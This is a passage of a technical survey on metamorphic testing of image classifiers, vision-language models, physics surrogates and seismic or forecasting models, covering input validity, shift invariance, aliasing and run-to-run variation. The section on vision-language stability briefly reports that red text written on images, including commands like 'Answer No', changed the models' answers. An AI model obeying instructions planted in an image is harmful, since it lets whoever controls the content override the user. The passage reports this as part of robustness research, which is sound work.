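People found most of the house-number images valid, but on average only 38% of the valid ones still showed a 5. For one tool, 90% were valid and only 9% were still 5s. In most of the apparent misclassifications, therefore, the classifier may have correctly read a different digit. Ordinary edits should preserve the digit more often, because these tools search for images that change the classifier's answer, and turning the image into another digit is an easy way to do that. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) also had people check both validity and labels, for images from newer generators.

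Because human checking is slow, Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, which reject pictures that look unlike the training data. The validators matched human judgements 78% of the time. Among the house-number pictures, they did worst on those from a tool that turned the numbers into plain black-and-white shapes. People judged 61% of these pictures valid, but each validator accepted at most 1%. This is a serious drawback for metamorphic testing, because testers need recognisable inputs that the training data lack in order to find gaps in that data, and validators of this kind reject them.

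Invalid inputs also make up a larger share of better models' failures. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes a tool that distorts inputs until a system fails. The researchers used it on a good and a poor digit classifier and showed people 90 failures from each. People misread 21 of the digits from the good classifier's failures, but only 8 from the poor one's.

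A repeat of the experiment used two networks that steer a simulated car. It defined validity by American road-design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. The tool found 142 roads on which the better network left the lane, and 141 of them had curves tighter than that. For the worse network, 173 of the 229 roads had curves that were too tight. A better model fails on fewer valid inputs, so a tester who doesn't check whether the edited inputs are valid will exaggerate its faults by a larger proportion than a poor model's.

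### Validity gating and numerical tolerance

For physical systems, testers can often check a relation's conditions before running the test. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* calls this validity gating and applies it to neural networks that predict how fluids flow. The researchers accept a relation only if it has a physical or software basis, the change meets the relation's preconditions, the boundaries and outputs still correspond after the change, and the tolerance is larger than the measurement error. Otherwise, they reject the relation, postpone it until they have better evidence, or keep it as a stress test whose violations do not count as faults. A test on an accepted relation can then end in any of the separate verdicts described earlier, so an input outside the domain is not counted as a model failure.

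Their main example is a network that predicts the flow past a cylinder in a channel. Mirroring the channel from top to bottom should mirror the predicted flow. The exact relation did not apply to the real test data, because the cylinder was 7.2 mm off centre and the grid points did not line up with their reflections. The researchers still used the relation as a stress test on six trained versions of the network, and all 180 tests failed. Because the uneven grid could have caused these failures or made them worse, they then built a perfectly symmetric grid, on which the relation does hold. All 18 tests on that grid also failed.

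In the first trial on the symmetric grid, the discrepancy was 110% of the size of the output, while the same network's median error in predicting the next moment of an ordinary test flow was about 2%. The symmetric channel had no cylinder and so was unlike the training data. The failure is real, but its size does not show how wrong the network would be in normal use.

Whether a relation passed the gate depended on the physics. In the cylinder data the fluid is incompressible, so as much must flow into any small region as flows out. The researchers rejected this relation for fast air flowing over a wing, where the air's density varied by a median factor of 2.25. They also rejected the mirror relation there, because the wing meets the air at an angle. Plausible relations often fail such checks. When three language models proposed 25 relations without seeing the conditions, a panel of other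 models accepted only 4 and kept 2 more as stress tests.

The tolerance condition guards against measurement error. To check that inflow equals outflow, a tester must calculate both from values at separate grid points, and on the cylinder's coarse grid even the reference simulation appeared to break the relation. An apparent imbalance in the network's prediction therefore didn't show that the network was at fault, and the researchers postponed the test. They instead compared the network's imbalance with the simulation's and counted a failure only if the network's was more than 50% larger. All 162 tests passed, but this shows only that the network was not much worse than the simulation on this measure.

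The threshold of 10⁻⁶ for the support vector machine allows for rounding, whereas the thresholds in *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* reflect how much deviation is acceptable in use. Testers should state which of these purposes their tolerance serves.

### Run-to-run variation and statistical tests

Fixing the random seed removes much of the variation between networks trained on the same data, but GPU calculations can still differ between runs. Dwarakanath and colleagues used CPUs for this reason.

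Statistical metamorphic testing measures how much results vary between training runs. In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (2025), ur Rehman and Izurieta tested two programs that train networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each relation, they trained 30 networks on the original images and 30 on edited ones, then tested whether the two groups differed by more than chance would explain.

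In one example, 25 of 30 networks trained on the original images label an X-ray as pneumonia, as do 23 of 30 trained on the transformed images. A tester who trained only one network on each version would find a disagreement about 32% of the time. But two networks trained on the original images would also disagree about 28% of the time, so almost all of the apparent violations would be due to run-to-run variation.

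Under the seven relations, predictions should not change significantly after blurring, sharpening, flipping, mirroring or rotating the X-rays, scattering dots over them, or adding a small rectangle near the edge. The researchers made each edit to both the training and test images, which affects the validity domain. Rotating every X-ray by 180 degrees is a fair test of a training program, but a finished model intended for upright X-rays need not handle upside-down ones.

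ur Rehman and Izurieta planted seven bugs in each program, and the relations together exposed six of the seven in both. They compared the groups by majority label, by label counts and, with two different tests, by average predicted probability. The total was the same each time, but individual relations generally caught more bugs when the comparison used probabilities. The bug that escaped made every network give the same output for every image, which satisfies any invariance.

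In this study, a difference counted as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, a correct program could fail on about one image in 20, so a tester who checks many images separately needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but will then miss more bugs. Training more networks reduces the number of missed bugs without adding false alarms, but it takes a lot of computation, and the study already used 60 training runs per relation.

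Measuring the baseline takes less computation for a finished model, because the tester only has to run the source input several times. Suppose a language model changes its answer to 8% of questions when they are repeated word for word and 9% when they are reworded. Rewording has almost no effect here, although the inconsistency on repeated questions is itself a problem.

### Does human inconsistency excuse a model?

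People have trouble with many edited inputs too. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, the two judges disagreed about the validity of 27% of the house-number pictures, compared with about 4% of the handwritten digits. In the experiment with good and poor digit classifiers, people were less sure of the digits that the good classifier had failed on than of those the poor one had failed on, even when they read them correctly. Their average confidence, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.46 for the good classifier's failures and 1.52 for the poor classifier's.

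There are two good arguments for considering how well people satisfy the same relation. First, in tasks such as reading handwriting or judging the sentiment of a sentence, the right answer is more or less what competent people would say, so if they disagree about the edited input, nobody can show that the relation holds for it. Second, when a model would replace a person, the person's error rate is a fairer standard than perfection. For example, a hospital that rejected every inconsistent model might keep a human procedure that is even less consistent.

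But many correct answers do not depend on human judgment. A Python program prints the same output after someone renames its variables, even if the new names confuse programmers. Models also fail on inputs that people find easy. One tool in Riccio and Tonella's study added slight noise to handwritten digits. Where the two judges agreed, they found that every picture was valid and 99% still showed the original digit, yet the classifier had misread all of them.

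Human disagreement can show that a relation is false or that an edit changed the input too much, but a wrong output is still wrong even if people disagree about it. Human error rates are more useful for deciding whether a model is good enough to use. To compare a model with people, researchers would need to give the same people both the source and the follow-up inputs and count how often their answers break the relation. Disagreement between two judges of one picture does not measure this, because each judge's own answers might still satisfy the relation.

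## Shifted, rescaled and re-exposed images

A photograph should keep its label when it shifts by one pixel. This is one of the safest metamorphic relations, because people cannot see the difference and so small a shift cannot change one object into another, as a half-turn can change a handwritten 6 into a 9. Image classifiers regularly break this relation, even though researchers had commonly assumed that the most widely used design guaranteed it.

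### Why convolution should give invariance

Each layer of a convolutional network has a set of small filters that respond to local patterns, such as an edge or, in later layers, an eye. The layer applies each filter at every position and records the responses in a grid called a feature map. If an eye in the photograph moves one pixel to the right, the strong response in the feature map also moves one place to the right, so the layer is equivariant to shifts. Many networks then average each feature map over all positions before assigning a label. The average does not depend on where the high values are, so the label should be invariant to shifts.

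Kunihiko Fukushima made this argument in the 1980s for the neocognitron, which inspired modern convolutional networks. Training gives another reason to expect invariance. Developers usually train on random crops of each photograph, a form of data augmentation, so the same object appears in many slightly different positions with the same label.

### Subsampling and aliasing

The argument assumes that the network keeps the response at every position. In practice, several layers save computation by keeping only every second value in each direction (called subsampling, or a stride of 2).

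In a feature map with one row of six positions, a filter might respond only at position 2, where the eye is. The row is then (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a layer that keeps positions 2, 4 and 6 outputs (1, 0, 0). If the photograph moves by one pixel, the row becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the layer outputs (0, 0, 0), so later layers receive no sign of the eye. If the photograph moves by one more pixel, the response reaches position 4 and the layer keeps it.

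In general, exact invariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the network's combined subsampling factor, which is the product of the factors of its layers. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives a combined factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts.

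According to the sampling theorem of signal processing, subsampling loses no information if it keeps at least two samples for every cycle of the signal's highest frequency. A single sharp peak contains very high frequencies, meaning that its values rise and fall quickly, so keeping half the samples is not enough. When a signal varies too fast for its samples, they look like samples of a slower signal. This effect, called aliasing, is why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. Azulay and Weiss prove that if a feature map meets the theorem's condition, its total over the kept positions is the same for every shift.

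The textbook remedy is to blur the signal before subsampling. Suppose the layer first replaces each value with twice that value plus its two neighbours. The peak at position 2 becomes (1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the layer keeps (2, 0, 0). The peak at position 3 becomes (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), and the layer keeps (1, 1, 0). The kept values sum to 2 in both cases.

### One-pixel shifts in older classifiers

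Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, comparing the labels each network gave to pairs of images that differed by a one-pixel edit. In one test, they took a random crop of each photograph and moved the crop diagonally by one pixel. In others, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a larger background, and then moved or enlarged it by one pixel. The three networks from the PyTorch software library changed their label in 6 to 7% of the pairs with crops and 18 to 20% of the pairs with a black background. The highest rates for any network were close to 30%. Each test used a single fixed edit per photograph, without searching for one that would change the label.

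The relation still applies to small pictures surrounded by black, even if the networks never trained on any. Its validity domain depends on the task, and people recognise the objects in these pictures just as well. Both pictures in a pair are also equally unusual, so their unfamiliarity might explain why a network mislabels them, but not why it gives them different labels.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer. A one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time for classifiers that used early layers, and the rate rose with depth, as would be expected if repeated subsampling were the cause.

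Data augmentation does not prevent the violations, because a network can fit its training images perfectly while being invariant only for images like them. ImageNet's photographs are far from a random sample of possible views. Nearly all its Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test photograph was by how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical nearly 30% of the time, even though these tests used the same kind of crop as the training.

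They found the same pattern when they trained networks themselves on CIFAR-10, a collection of images only 32 pixels wide. Adding shrunken and shifted copies to the training data made a network more stable mainly for images shrunk and shifted in the same way. A network without any subsampling was perfectly invariant, even at image sizes absent from its training data, and it was about as accurate as an otherwise similar network that did subsample (both near 80%). High accuracy on this task therefore doesn't require breaking the relation. However, avoiding subsampling takes more computation, and the amount becomes prohibitive for larger images.

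### Blurring inside the network

Blurring takes much less computation, but designers had mostly dropped it for max-pooling, another way of shrinking feature maps, because max-pooling made networks more accurate. Max-pooling divides the map into blocks and keeps the largest value in each. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows how this breaks the relation. With blocks of two, the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). The same row shifted by one place becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), with a total of 4 instead of 2.

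Zhang's repair treats max-pooling as two steps, first taking the maximum at every position, which preserves equivariance, and then subsampling, which breaks it. Adding a blur between the steps gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) for the original row and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) for the shifted one. The two outputs are closer together, and each now adds up to 3.

On ImageNet, the strongest blur cut ResNet-50's violation rate, the share of random pairs of shifts that received different labels, from 10.8% to 8.7%. Doubling the number of layers cut it by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small pictures placed on a background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels.

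They attribute the remaining violations to the nonlinear steps that follow each blur. In the six-position example, blurring and subsampling produced (2, 0, 0) for one position of the eye and (1, 1, 0) for the other. If the next step sets every value below 1.5 to zero, as a network may learn to do, the totals change from 2 and 2 to 2 and 0. A blur therefore cannot guarantee invariance, because the result also depends on what the later layers have learned.

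In another experiment, Zhang let a network adjust its blur during training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy held up, but the share of matching labels fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training rewarded only correct labels, so it did nothing to preserve the blur.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and process each patch as a unit. Cutting an image into patches is equivalent to a convolution whose stride is the patch width, so a transformer subsamples in one step, while a convolutional network spreads the subsampling over several layers. Most transformers also label each patch with its position, which directly breaks equivariance.

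*Alias-Free ViT* describes a transformer that avoids both problems. It replaces the single cut with several smaller steps, blurs before each one, and omits the position labels. Its attention, the operation that combines information from different patches, compares features with each other instead of comparing patches as standard attention does. To compare two features, it multiplies them at each position and adds up the products. This sum does not change when the image shifts, because both features shift together.

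The small version of the original model gave the same label after a random cyclic shift for 91.4% of images. The redesign raised this to 99.5%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 82.0% to 81.8%. The original model labelled only 70.9% of images correctly at every position on a grid of shifts, so for about 11% of images, getting the right label depended on the picture's position. The redesigned model labelled 81.3% correctly at every position, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy, but the added steps make it slower to run.

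Another repair selects which positions to keep based on the feature map itself. It gives perfect consistency for whole-pixel shifts, but only 94.0% for half-pixel shifts.

### Cyclic and realistic shifts

A proof that a model is invariant to cyclic shifts does not cover realistic shifts, because a cyclic shift keeps every pixel of the image, while a turning camera brings new content into view.

Shifman and Weiss tested realistic shifts by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible in every crop, so the edits stay inside the validity domain. They checked whether the class label changed and whether the network's internal representation of the image kept the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 photographs of the same class. The second check matters because developers often feed these representations into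 other programs, such as image search.

A convolutional network built to be perfectly invariant to cyclic shifts did much better than the others, but for 2.7% of photographs at least one realistic one-pixel shift still changed the class, and for 10.2% at least one changed the nearest neighbour.

The most accurate model in the study, at 84.1%, was DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The table gives the share of results that changed, with and without a repair called crop selection. The "random" columns give average rates and the "worst" columns give worst-case rates.

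| Result and largest shift | DINOv2, random | DINOv2, worst | With crop selection, random | With crop selection, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class label, 1 pixel | 2.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, 1 pixel | 15.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Class label, 9 pixels | 4.1% | 15.8% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, 9 pixels | 25.2% | 73.1% | 10.7% | 36.9% |

The 6.6% for class labels is a better estimate than the 37.6% of how many photographs a one-pixel shift can cause DINOv2 to get wrong in at least one version. It is about half the 13.6% reported earlier for ResNet-50. Shifman and Weiss emphasise the 37.6% and describe it as a significant change in the representation, but this overstates the change. If two photographs of golf balls are almost equally similar to a third, a tiny change in the representation is enough to swap them. There is also no correct answer to which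 golf ball is the most similar, so a swap does not show that either result was wrong.

Large training sets alone have not made image classifiers robust to small shifts. OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, changed its predicted class for 14.6% of photographs under the worst-case one-pixel shift, a slightly higher rate than ResNet-50's.

### Crop selection

Crop selection works with any trained classifier without retraining. The program computes a score from the pixels of each possible crop of the image and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the shifted image also contains that crop and it still scores highest, the classifier receives identical pixels both times and must give the same answer. The score doesn't have to reflect where the object is. One of the two scoring functions that Shifman and Weiss tried uses a fixed random pattern, and it works almost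 as well as the other, which is designed to detect blob-like regions.

The method can fail when the winning crop lies near the edge, because a shift may then push it out of view or bring in a new crop with a higher score. For an image n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that no shift changes the chosen crop is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

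provided the highest score is equally likely to be anywhere. With the study's 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel images, the bound for one-pixel shifts is (83/87)², or 91%. The measured results are better because a good classifier often gives the same answer for different crops.

Cropping gives the classifier less of the picture, which lowers its accuracy. DINOv2's fell from 84.1% to 82.4% with the blob-seeking score and to 82.7% with the random one. Larger crops would lose less accuracy but leave fewer positions to choose from, and for 224-pixel crops of a 256-pixel image, the same formula guarantees only 78%. The guarantee also drops quickly for larger shifts, to 42% for nine pixels in the study's own setting.

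### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 edited versions of each image. For some, they shifted the image sideways with wraparound, cropped it or padded it, in each case by up to 16 pixels. For others, they scaled it down by a tenth, rotated it by 30 degrees in either direction, or wrote a short phrase across it in red.

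On NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs, 4 to 9% of the edits changed the answer, depending on which of five open models was tested. Between 23 and 52% of the images had at least one changed answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two commercial models that newer ones have since replaced, were no more stable. Sideways shifts changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's, with at least one changed answer on 19% of the images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini.

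The 27 edits together changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers for 93% of images, but the red text alone did so for 92%. Some of the phrases were commands, such as "Answer 'No'". Obeying a command written in an image is a security problem, but it has little to do with tolerating shifts. Rotation results also need careful interpretation, because some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing, depend on which way is up. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated these questions from the rest and found that their answers changed more often, as they should, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

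Answers that stayed the same under every visual edit were more often right. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. No edit changed its answer on 71% of the questions, and it was right on 88% of those. This implies about 56% accuracy on the remaining questions, little better than guessing between two options. Some of the instability therefore probably comes from questions that the model could not really answer, even when its answer to the unedited image was correct.

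Different models tend to give unstable answers to the same questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of small open models' answers to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were right. At a precision of 92%, their predictor identified 40% of the correct answers, compared with 21% for a predictor that used Gemini's own confidence.

### Rescaling across a threshold

Many recent vision-language models process images differently depending on their size. For example, they may cut a large image into more tiles or divide it into a different grid of patches. The number of tiles must be a whole number, so enlarging an image by a single pixel can change how the model divides it. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the correct answer, 24, is printed below the name "LOPEZ". When the image's height changed by one pixel, MiniCPM-V-4.5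 used two tiles instead of four and answered 1 instead of 24.

To measure the effect of such switches, Lin and colleagues took pairs of images one pixel apart and compared those that fell on opposite sides of a threshold with nearby pairs that did not. Across seven models and four benchmarks, crossing a threshold made answers change between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often. The largest increase, 10.5 points for InternVL3-8B, is based on fewer than 200 images.

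Crossing a threshold changes both the pixels and the arrangement, so the researchers also varied each separately in four of the models. Changing only the arrangement caused 3.6 to 7.9 points more flips than changing only the pixels. Using the same arrangement for both images made all four models' answers more consistent. Using the more detailed of the two arrangements also made three of the models more accurate, though they had to process 24 to 44% more image data.

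The models could often still read the information they needed. Lin and colleagues collected 300 errors that disappeared when they changed only the arrangement. In 178 of them, the model could read out the relevant text under the arrangement that had caused the error if told what to read. Asking the model to check its answer corrected 33 of these 178 errors. Pointing it to the right part of the image and having it transcribe the text before answering raised the total to 147. Further help raised it to 173, or 97%, but the researchers had to use the known answers or annotations to choose among the model's transcriptions. A deployed system would have neither, so the 97% figure doesn't show how many errors an automatic repair could correct.

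### Small changes in exposure

In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models on multi-step physics questions with pictures. They made each picture brighter or darker by 0.45 to 0.65 exposure values, which changes the amount of light by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. GPT-5.5 answered 93.2% of the original questions correctly, and its answer flipped for 9.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 was almost as accurate, at 91.8%, but its answer flipped for 21.7%. Flip rates were much higher for two small open models, at 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

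These are worst-case rates, because Jung and colleagues drew 15 random exposure changes for each picture and counted a question if any of them changed the answer. If the answer to each affected question changed on only one of the 15 versions, the violation rate over pairs would be about 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. By the inequality for worst-case rates, both models could have the published rates without being any less accurate on the edited pictures.

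Run-to-run variation is a bigger concern. For the open models, the researchers fixed every source of randomness, and repeating one complete experiment reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. They report no such control for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which they could reach only through the companies' servers. Over 15 independent tries, a 0.7% chance of a different answer to the same unedited picture would be enough to produce GPT-5.5's whole flip rate, and a 1.6% chance would produce Claude Opus 4.8's. The study therefore shows that both models' answers vary, but not how much of the variation is due to exposure.

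The flips cluster on particular questions. Of the 41 questions on which GPT-5.5 flipped, Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped on 31, compared with about 20 expected by chance. But random variation probably also clusters on hard questions, so the overlap does not show whether the edits caused the flips. Sending each unedited picture 15 times would show this, by measuring how often the answers change without an edit.

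For the open models, where randomness is not a problem, Jung and colleagues traced how a flip develops. A vision-language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences those that follow. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text for two exposures of a robot scene until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. The reasoning then diverged and led to different answers. Such splits nearly always happen where no next token is clearly the most likely. At 93% of them, the probabilities of the two most likely tokens were less than 0.3 apart, compared with 12% of the points where the texts did not split.

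The repair adjusts the model's internal state at these undecided points. When exposure changes flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, the repair restored the original answer in 64.5% of cases, but it also changed 12.6% of the model's answers to unedited pictures.

### Changes inside the model

A model can give the same answer to two images while processing them differently. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) measured how far editing an image moved its internal representation in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. They expressed this movement as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated images. Cyclic shifts moved the representation by 4%, reductions in size by 5 to 6% and rotations by 9%. Text written across the image moved it by 78%, yet the model still chose the same answer option about four times out of five.

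The 78% overstates the change in how the model represents the image, because the researchers measured it from the model's free-form answer, so it also includes differences in wording. They therefore rely more on a representation taken just before the answer begins. Text moved that representation, too, about 12 times as far as a shift did. But ordinary shifts and rescaling caused little drift by either measure.

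Cyclic shifts violated the relation by changing 6.2% of the answers, and reductions in size did so by changing about 8%. Across nearly 28,000 pairs, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points.

Larger models were not more stable. Between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, but the share of images with at least one changed answer also rose, from 47% to 67%. Part of this increase came from text written on the images, which changed 20% of the smaller model's answers and 32% of the larger one's. The text usually named an answer option. When Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B, named options changed 19% of answers, random letters 6% and empty boxes 4%, so most of the effect came from the text's meaning rather than the pixels it covered.

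## Noise and time shifts in signals and forecasts

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the ground motion at a seismic station or the number of cars that pass a sensor every 15 minutes. Testers can add noise to a time series, move it or rescale it, much as they do with an image. But a forecasting model's output has to depend on the newest data, so noise in that data will have some effect on the forecast. A "time shift" can also mean three different edits, each with a different correct result.

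### The noise relation

Write x for the recent history of a series, n for random measurement noise and f(x) for the model's forecast of the next value. The noise relation is

|f(x + n) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε must be greater than zero, because any model that uses its input will sometimes react to noise. A natural choice is a multiple of σ, the standard deviation (typical size) of the noise. A single draw of noise may be unusually large, so a careful tester adds many different draws to the same history, one at a time, and compares the standard deviation of the resulting forecasts with ε.

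Two simple forecasting rules show how the more accurate model on clean data can be the less accurate one under noise. One rule extends the straight line through the last two values, so it predicts 2x(t) − x(t−1). It is exact on every straight line. For the series 10, 12, 14, it predicts 2 × 14 − 12 = 16. The other rule repeats the last value, so it predicts 14 and is wrong by 2 at every step of this series.

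Suppose each measurement has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Doubling an error quadruples its variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the variances of independent errors add up. The line-extending forecast therefore has a variance of 4σ² + σ² = 5σ² and a standard deviation of √5σ, or about 2.24σ, compared with σ for repeating the last value. With a tolerance of 1.5σ, the line-extending forecast breaks the relation even though it is perfect on clean data, while repeating the last value satisfies the relation despite always being wrong.

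Enough noise also changes which of the two forecasts is more accurate. On a series that rises by m per step, with noise of standard deviation σ, extending the line has a mean squared error of 5σ², and repeating the last value has a mean squared error of m² + σ². Repeating the last value is more accurate once σ exceeds m/2, which is 1 for the series above.

A rule can be exact on straight lines without amplifying noise. Extending the best-fitting line through the last ten values turns noise with standard deviation σ into forecast noise of about 0.68σ. Tests on clean straight lines alone cannot distinguish this rule from the rule that uses two values, however many lines are held out, which is a very simple case of underspecification.

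The kind of noise matters as well as its size. If the noise changes slowly enough that the last two values have the same error n, the line-extending forecast is off by 2n − n = n. If the error changes sign at every step, the forecast is off by 2n + n = 3n. Tests should therefore use the kind of noise the sensor will pick up. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed, 2025) tests a detector of tiny earthquakes by adding pump noise from a site in Spain to recordings from Canada.

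The noise relation is false if the added change could be real. When a share price jumps, for example, the best forecast of the next price usually jumps too. The data alone may not show whether a sudden change is a real event or a faulty reading, so the tester has to know how noisy the measurements are.

Artificial data avoid this problem. *TimeGym* (Seca, 2021) describes a program that generates series from known patterns, adds noise, and scores forecasts against the noise-free values. For a constant level plus noise, the best forecast is the average of past values, but a nearest-neighbour forecaster did not converge to this average. It also missed the slope of rising series, which Auto-ARIMA, a classical statistical method, captured despite the noise.

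### What a time shift should change

| Edit | What should stay the same | What should move | When the relation is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an event within a fixed window | Whether there is an event, and its type | The arrival time within the window | The shift pushes part of the event out of the window |
| Slide the window one step along a recording | The arrival time on the clock, or the forecast for a given date | The arrival's position in the window | The new measurement contains information that should change the result |
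| Give the same values new dates | The forecast values | The dates of the forecasts | The day of the week, a holiday or the season matters |

Sliding the window is the hardest of these to test on a forecaster, because each new measurement adds information. A forecast for Friday may rightly change between Wednesday and Thursday once Thursday's measurement is known. A tester can remove this effect by setting the new measurement equal to the model's own forecast for it. With either of the simple rules above, the forecasts for later dates then stay the same.

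If a time shift gives the data new dates, whether the relation holds depends on the size of the shift. Moving a series of traffic counts by three days turns a Wednesday into a Saturday, so the forecast should change. Moving it by seven days keeps the day of the week but may turn a working day into a holiday.

### An outage forecaster from 2019

*Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) tested an application that companies were already using to predict computer outages. The application forecast quantities such as memory use and warned of an outage if a forecast crossed a threshold. One part computed correlations to help users choose the inputs. The other was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

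The researchers wrote 19 relations, ten for the correlations and nine for the network. The application had already passed the usual validation on separate data, but the relations exposed eight previously unknown issues, four in each part. One of the relations the network broke is a severe version of the noise relation, in which a search program looks for a very small change to the real history that doubles the forecast.

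Some of the eight issues are broken expectations rather than proven defects. For example, one relation requires the correlation to stay the same after the tester adds an extreme outlier. The relation holds only for a program that is supposed to remove outliers first. A correct implementation of the correlation formula violates it, and in the researchers' example, a single outlier changes the correlation from 0.98 to −0.13.

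Dwarakanath and colleagues did not have the application's code, so they planted bugs in a similar network that forecasts shop sales. The relations caught 29 of the 44 bugs. In one relation, the tester adds a constant, such as 309, to every sales figure in the training and test data and retrains the network. The forecasts should then rise by the same amount.

Retraining the model on identical data changed its forecasts substantially. Over ten runs, the first forecast ranged from 33 to 83 sales. The researchers computed a 95% confidence interval of 63.4 to 81.6 from these runs and proposed reporting a bug if a result after an edit fell outside it. But this interval is for the average of ten runs, and a single run varies much more. Two of the ten unedited runs fall outside it, so a tester who retrained once per relation would often report bugs that do not exist. More baseline runs would narrow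 the interval and make false alarms more frequent. A sound test would compare groups of edited and unedited runs, as ur Rehman and Izurieta did.

### Earthquake arrivals and window position

An earthquake sends out fast P waves and slower S waves. Seismologists locate the earthquake using the waves' arrival times, which programs called phase pickers read from recordings. Zhu and Beroza (2018), in *PhaseNet*, trained a neural picker on about 623,000 recordings from Northern California in which analysts had marked both arrivals. For each hundredth of a second, PhaseNet outputs the probabilities of a P arrival, an S arrival and noise. It takes the peaks in the P and S probabilities as the arrival times.

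On about 79,000 held-out recordings, PhaseNet had an F1 score of 0.896 for P waves and 0.801 for S waves, compared with 0.558 and 0.165 for an older automatic picker. F1 combines the share of picks that are correct, here within 0.1 seconds, with the share of true arrivals that the picker finds. Zhu and Beroza expected PhaseNet to work reliably on noisy data and on recordings of any length.

PhaseNet's design does not guarantee that a pick keeps the same absolute time when the window moves. The network keeps every fourth value in each of four stages, so away from the edges it is exactly equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of 4⁴ = 256 samples, or 2.56 seconds. Other shifts can cause the aliasing that also affects image classifiers. PhaseNet also divides each recording by its standard deviation within the window, so a strong tremor that enters at one end shrinks a weak arrival elsewhere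 in the window.

In *Caution*, Park, Beroza and Ellsworth (2022) reported that neural pickers could produce different picks from the same recording depending on how the user cut it into windows, and that even a small change to the waveform could alter the output substantially. They showed that this effect changed how many true and false picks a model produced for the start of the 2019 earthquake sequence near Ridgecrest, California.

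The classical method, STA/LTA, isn't affected by where the window starts, because it does the same calculation at every moment. It divides the average signal strength over a short stretch by the average over a longer one and reports an arrival when the ratio exceeds a threshold. But it often mistakes noise for an earthquake and gives less precise arrival times, so here too the more consistent method is less accurate.

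### Arrivals at restricted positions

Training data can make the dependence on position worse. Archives often store recordings cut around a known arrival. In *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region* (2025), for example, every record starts one second before the P wave. A classifier trained on these records without changes would only get examples with the arrival at that position.

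*Which picker fits my data?* (Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar restriction in a picker called GPD. GPD uses a four-second window, and every arrival in its original training data lay between seconds 1 and 3. In a continuous recording, an arrival can fall anywhere in the window, but the training data had no arrivals in the first or last second. Held-out recordings cut the same way also lack these arrivals.

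The usual remedy is to train on shifted copies. Shaheen, bin Waheed and colleagues trained a detector for small earthquakes at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands (*Deep learning for low-magnitude earthquake detection on a multi-level sensor network*, 2021). They used each 30-second earthquake window 17 times, with the earthquake signal arriving at a different time in each copy, for example 3, 12 or 18 seconds after the start. They also shifted the noise windows in the same way, so that the detector could not learn to associate shifted copies with earthquakes.

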